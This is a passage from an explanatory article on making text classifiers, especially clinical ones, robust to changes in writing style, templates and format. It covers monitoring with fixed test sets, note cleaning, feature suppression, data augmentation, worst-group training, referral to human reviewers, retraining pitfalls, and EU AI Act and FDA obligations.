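Here risk means the model's average loss, such as its error rate. A new address at the top of every note would trigger this alarm only if it made the model's decisions worse.

### Rerunning fixed test documents

An operator can also keep a set of labelled documents and regularly run them through the system in several formats, such as the old template, the new template, and a version with line breaks removed. Because the content and correct labels stay the same, any change in the results must come from the format, the software, the model, or randomness in the model's output.

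Comparing a classifier's results on two versions of the same documents makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose 200 messages are each formatted with the old and new templates, and the new template causes 12 new errors and corrects 3 old ones. If the template had no overall effect on accuracy, each of these 15 changes would be equally likely to be a new error or a correction, and 12 or more would be new errors less than 2 per cent of the time. Rerunning the same set can also reveal that a supplier has replaced a hosted model, even if the documents in use have not changed.

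*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea further by reproducing the changes observed in new data in old data with known labels, then measuring the model's performance on the result. An operator has to know what caused a change to reproduce it correctly. For example, if the share of notes without a recorded age rises from 2 to 20 per cent, the software may be losing ages at random, or one group of patients may have stopped giving them. Deleting ages at random from old notes would reproduce only the first case. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating population changes from data faults generally made the performance estimates more accurate.

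Testing on a fixed set of documents cannot detect changes in how people write. In the two-cue example, the model would still score 95 per cent on the stored messages. Adding a version of each message rewritten in the opposite style would expose the problem in advance. The model's decision always follows style, so every decision would flip and accuracy on the rewritten messages would be 5 per cent.

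The stored labels also go out of date if the clinic changes its definition of urgency. If the test documents enter the system as clean text, they bypass the scanning and extraction steps, where a new layout may cause the most errors. Sending some of them through as faxes or PDFs would test those steps, but only for the layouts the operator thought to include.

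## Making classifiers less sensitive to style and format

Developers and operators can reduce the effect of style and format at each of the several stages a document goes through before anyone acts on its score. The simplest place to start is the text itself.

### Cleaning the input

Converting documents to a standard format before classification removes some differences in layout. A program might replace tabs and non-breaking spaces with ordinary spaces, rejoin words split at line breaks, and use the same heading for the same section in every document. If it processes training documents and new ones the same way, the differences it removes can no longer affect the score. But it can also remove content. Putting a medical note in lower case turns "AIDS" into "aids", so a word-count model can no longer distinguish the disease from the "aids" in "hearing aids".

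When a hospital renames its fields or codes, a table can translate the old names into the new ones. This works best if each old code has one clear equivalent. Otherwise, broader categories may be safer, as they were when Nestor and colleagues grouped intensive-care codes by meaning. In a study of the move to ICD-10, Lee and colleagues found that keeping only the first three characters of diagnosis codes reduced 6,629 codes to 1,474 in one dataset and raised the AUROC. They suggest that many full codes were too rare for the model to learn. Broad categories could still do harm in a task that depends on finer distinctions.

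Copied and templated text is harder to remove because it is mixed in with what the doctor typed. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*, present a program called TRACE that does this in two stages:

1. The Epic record system logs which templates and earlier notes went into each note. TRACE compares the note with those sources and marks matching passages of at least 50 characters.
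2. It then searches for long sentences and paragraphs that recur. A passage found in more than five patients' notes counts as template text, and one that recurs within a single patient's notes counts as copied.

TRACE deletes template text and all but the first instance of each copied passage. In the complete records of 1,000 patients at Stanford, it removed 47.3 per cent of all characters. Two physicians reviewed a sample of passages without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. They thought the note's author had typed at most 6.6 per cent of the characters that TRACE marked as template text, though they were unsure about another 7 to 16 per cent.

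Cleaning the notes hardly changed accuracy. When Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted facts from them, average F1 rose by 0.004 for liver-transplant patients and fell by 0.009 for obstetric patients. Training classifiers on cleaned rather than original notes changed AUROC by less than 0.005, both for predicting severe bleeding after childbirth and for predicting readmission to hospital.

However, the balance between misses and false alarms shifted. For bleeding, the odds of catching a true case fell by 22 per cent, which would lower a sensitivity of 60 per cent to about 54, while specificity rose. For readmission, sensitivity rose and specificity fell. The researchers chose a separate threshold for each version, which may explain part of the shift. A hospital that starts cleaning its notes should therefore recheck its threshold.

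TRACE is mainly meant to reduce the computation needed to process long records, and nobody has yet tested whether it helps a model transfer between hospitals. The researchers trained and tested each classifier within one health system and name transfer as a next step. Because of the minimum length, TRACE could also leave a short default sentence such as "Denies chest pain" in place.

### Suppressing template features inside the model

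Another option is to leave the text alone and remove the template's effect inside the model. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a model's internal vector for each token into a few active features from a list of thousands. A language model read the passages that activated each feature most strongly and labelled what the feature represented. If it called a feature a formatting or de-identification artefact in all three of its attempts, and unrelated to death, the researchers subtracted that feature during fine-tuning:

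new vector = old vector − Σ (feature's activation × feature's direction)

They tested this on 49,832 discharge notes, predicting which patients would die within 30 days of leaving hospital. They also tried deleting the artefacts from the text. The table gives the AUROC for two encoders, with the autoencoder inserted at two different layers.

| Encoder and layer | Ordinary fine-tuning | Artefacts deleted from text | Artefact features suppressed |
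|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 |
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 |

Deleting the text helped in only one of the four cases, and suppressing the features helped in three. With another type of autoencoder, suppression helped ClinicalBERT but slightly lowered Clinical-Longformer's AUROC.

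These results are weak evidence about performance on new templates, because the training and test notes came from the same hospital. Removing a useful shortcut should have lowered these scores, but most rose, so the suppressed features were probably closer to noise. Clinicians also did not check the language model's decisions about which features were artefacts.

### Restyled copies

Developers can also change what the model learns from. The simplest method is to add copies of the training documents in other styles, with the same labels. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, applied this to clinical notes. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, so a model can learn to recognise the caregiver's style instead of the illness. The researchers had a language model rewrite each note as other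 caregivers might have written it, then trained a classifier to minimise

loss = (1/NK) Σᵢ Σ_c ℓ( h(xᵢ(c)), yᵢ )

Here *N* is the number of notes, *K* is the number of caregivers, xᵢ(c) is note *i* in the style of caregiver *c*, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ measures the error of the classifier *h*. Feder and colleagues report that classifiers trained this way are more accurate on unfamiliar data than those trained for invariance by other methods.

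In the two-cue example, if every casual message gains a formal copy and every formal message a casual one, style matches the correct label exactly half of the time. The weight on style falls from 2.94 to ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, which leaves the symptom-only model. That model's accuracy doesn't fall when the clinic moves its patients to the app, but before the move it is 10 percentage points lower than the original model's.

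The rewriting need not be perfect. If it fails to change the style of a fifth of the copies, style predicts the correct label 59 per cent of the time and has a weight of 0.36, still too small to outweigh the symptom cue.

Mistakes about content are more serious. Feder and colleagues give the example of a caregiver who always records blood pressure. A language model imitating this caregiver's notes may invent a reading for a patient whose original note has none, so Feder and colleagues also give the model information from the patient's record. *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration* (2025) uses a similar safeguard. Its prompt lists the clinical terms that the rewrite must keep, and the researchers then measure how many terms were kept and how much the model invented.

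An alternative that takes fewer resources is to hide some words during training so that the model can't depend on them. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) tested this on a classifier that sorts medical publications by type of study. Heavy rewording turned 25 per cent of the original classifier's correct answers into errors. Hiding named entities in half of the training examples made the classifier more robust, with an F1 of 0.601 on the reworded texts. Adding training on examples altered to mislead the classifier raised the F1 only to 0.604.

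### Penalties and worst-group training

Instead of adding copies, developers can penalise a model for treating styles differently. They train it to minimise

ordinary loss + λ × difference between styles

where a larger λ enforces invariance more strictly. If the label causes the text, Veitch and colleagues measure the difference by comparing the scores of casual and formal documents that have the same label. This requires no rewriting, but it does require a record of each document's style, or something that stands in for it, such as whether the message came from the app.

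Worst-group training, also called group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the loss on whichever group has the highest loss. In the two-cue example, the groups are the four combinations of style and urgency. The original model always follows style, so it is 100 per cent accurate on casual urgent and formal routine messages and 0 per cent accurate on the other two groups. A model that uses only symptoms is 85 per cent accurate on all four. Worst-group training would select the second model even though its average accuracy on the training messages is 10 points lower.

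Recent results are encouraging but concern groups defined by something other than writing style. In *STaR-DRO* (2026), where the groups were categories of clinical content, standard worst-group training lowered the loss of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and a refined version lowered it by a further 34 per cent on average.

Worst-group training also can't help with a group missing from the training data. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) makes this point about hospital scans. The method improved the overall score, but at one centre every version of the model almost completely failed to recognise COVID-19. A new document template would also be a missing group.

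### Tests in later years and other hospitals

The best-known clinical test of these methods showed no consistent benefit. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) used intensive-care records from one Boston hospital to predict death, long stays, sepsis and the need for a ventilator. They trained models on patients from 2008 to 2016 and tested them on patients from 2017 to 2019.

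Some of the methods were for domain generalisation, which uses differences between the training years to prepare a model for years it has not seen. They included worst-group training and several invariance penalties. Others were for domain adaptation and also used unlabelled data from up to 1,500 patients from the test years. Some of the resulting models did slightly better than models trained in the ordinary way and others slightly worse, with AUROC differing by at most 0.05.

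Newer training data made more difference. The table shows the results for sepsis in 2017–2019. Every model flagged patients whose predicted risk was above 10 per cent.

| Training data and method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010, ordinary | 57% | 64% |
| 2008–2016, ordinary | 76% | 68% |
| 2008–2016 and 1,500 unlabelled newer patients, adaptation | 75% | 68% |
| 2017–2019, ordinary | 61% | 74% |

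The model trained up to 2016 also used data from about three times as many patients as the first, so its advantage isn't only due to newer data. But training on 2017–2019 alone, with fewer patients, raised AUROC by up to 0.071 over training on 2008–2016. This is good evidence that newer data helps, although the benefit was less clear for death and ventilation. The 2017–2019 model is a best case, because a hospital would not yet have those outcomes when it needed the predictions.

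Later studies partly revise this result. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) used records of about 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases on three continents. Its method penalises a model whose predictions are too high on average at one hospital and too low at another. The method reduced the squared error in predicting a measure of kidney function by about 1 per cent on several unfamiliar databases and by about 3 per cent on the least similar one, from a children's hospital in China.

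These gains depend on choosing the penalty's strength well. The usual method, which leaves out one training database at a time, gave values that were too low for the least similar hospitals. Even so, for some databases, ordinary training would have needed about twice as many local patients to match a small gain from the penalty.

*Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a larger benefit. Training a model to ignore differences in practice between hospitals raised AUROC by 2.3 points at a hospital it had not seen and reduced calibration error by 29 per cent, with no loss at the training hospitals. However, the study held out only one hospital. Hospitals may also differ more consistently than years do, which would give such methods more to learn from. Guo et al. and Londschien et al. both used structured records, so their results are only indirect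 evidence about text.

### Does invariance discard useful evidence?

A model that ignores style or format can't use them even when they are informative. For example, a hospital might use one template only for palliative care, so the template's heading would be strong evidence that a patient is likely to die soon. Mu and Chen acknowledge that some of the features they suppress may carry valid information, and recommend that experts review the list.

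This objection still applies despite a theorem by Veitch and colleagues, which compares invariant models only with each other. They proved that, under certain conditions, the invariant model with the lowest loss on the training data also has the lowest loss of any invariant model on the new data. The main conditions are that only the association between style and label changes, and that each label stays as common as it was in the training data. A model that uses style may still do better than any invariant model if the association survives in the new data.

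Invariance is a particularly poor choice when the same words mean different things on different forms. In the earlier example of an intake form, 60 per cent of old notes that mentioned chest pain were urgent, compared with 25 per cent of new ones. Suppose a clinic receives equal numbers of these old and new notes. A model that ignores the form gives each note a 42.5 per cent chance of urgency, flags none of them at a threshold of 0.5, and is right 57.5 per cent of the time. A model that uses the form flags only the old notes and is right 67.5 per cent of the time. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) proves more generally that when the relation between text and label differs between sources, a model that uses the source can do better than one trained on pooled data without it.

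Using the form in this way requires labelled notes from each form, so it can't help when a new form first arrives. The better remedy therefore depends on the attribute. Extra spaces carry almost no information about a patient's illness, so a classifier can ignore them with little loss of accuracy. Ignoring a specialist template or a panicked tone could reduce accuracy more, and developers should measure that loss on data from several clinics or periods before they train a classifier to ignore either.

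### Averaging and referral to people

Operators can also reduce errors caused by format without changing the model, by running each document in several formats and averaging the scores or taking a majority vote. Suppose a prompted model is right 80 per cent of the time in any one format. If its errors in different formats are independent, a vote over five formats is right 94 per cent of the time. If it misclassifies the same documents in every format, the vote is no more accurate than a single format. Running five formats also takes about five times as much computation, and changing the format does not address errors caused by the writer's choice of words.

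Another way is to send unfamiliar or uncertain documents to people, as the Texas essay-scoring system does. In the two-cue example, a clinic could have nurses read every message on which the cues disagree, since the model is only 77 per cent confident about these. If the nurses are always right, this has the following effect:

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that nurses read | 18.5% | 50% |
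| Accuracy without nurses | 95% | 50% |
| Accuracy with nurses | 99.3% | 92.5% |

The nurses prevent most of the loss, but their workload almost triples. That increase is a useful warning, provided the clinic doesn't respond by lowering the confidence threshold below which the model refers documents to them. Referral fails when the model is confident about unfamiliar text, as the AI-text detectors were, because nobody then sees the documents it gets wrong.

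### Retraining and the model's own errors

Retraining on recent documents is the most direct remedy for a lasting change. How much local data it needs depends on how unusual the site is. For most of the adult databases that Londschien and colleagues studied, the records from other hospitals were as useful as those of 1,500 to 15,000 local patients. With 10,000 to 50,000 local patients, hospitals did best using only their own records. With fewer, they usually did best by training a model on outside records and then adjusting it with their own. For the Chinese children's hospital, the outside records were only as useful as those of about 100 local patients when predicting blood-test results.

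Retraining can preserve a model's errors if the model influenced the new labels. Suppose the clinic in the two-cue example now receives 500 casual and 500 formal messages, and half of each are urgent, so style no longer predicts urgency. The model flags all the casual messages, and nurses read them and label them correctly. Nobody reads the formal messages, so the clinic records them all as routine, although 250 are urgent.

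If the clinic retrains the model on these records alone, the new model learns to use symptoms to classify casual messages, which is an improvement. It also learns to classify every formal message as not urgent, so it misses the same 250 patients. It is 92.5 per cent accurate when measured against the clinic's records, but its true accuracy is 67.5 per cent. Each further round of retraining would repeat the error, because still nobody would read the formal messages.

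To fix this, the clinic needs correct labels for some messages that the model did not flag, not more records of the kind it already has. It can get those labels from the random samples used to audit the model.

### Changing a form

An organisation can avoid some failures if its staff tell the classifier's owner before they change a form. Staff who edit a template may not know that software reads it. A register of the fields, headings and templates that each classifier depends on would let them check.

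The owner can then test the new form before everyone uses it. To learn whether the form also changes what patients write, the clinic can give each patient the old or the new version at random. Copying old messages into the new layout can't show this. The season and the mix of illnesses affect both groups equally, so a difference in accuracy larger than chance would explain must come from the form.

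A parallel run takes time if urgent cases are rare. By the same statistical standard as the earlier audits, detecting a rise in the false negative rate from 10 to 20 per cent takes about 157 urgent messages on each form. If a tenth of all messages are urgent, staff have to label about 1,570 messages on each form. Staff can also use the results to check whether the threshold needs to move. Keeping the old form available until the test ends lets the clinic return to it if accuracy falls.

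### Legal duties in the European Union and the United States

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that mark students' work or triage emergency patients, to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in the environment where they operate, and their instructions for use must state their accuracy. If a system continues to learn in use, its developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs, which resembles the retraining problem described above.

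Article 72 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to have a documented plan for monitoring it after release, and to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Neither article sets a maximum loss of accuracy or specifically requires a test when a form changes. The duties don't apply yet, because an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

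In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. A manufacturer generally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. However, Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" in advance, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission. For AI software, nonbinding FDA guidance recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

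Such a plan could cover retraining a model on notes from a new template, but it governs only the manufacturer's changes to the software. A hospital that redesigns its own form has not modified the device, so the manufacturer may not find out unless their contract requires the hospital to report the change.
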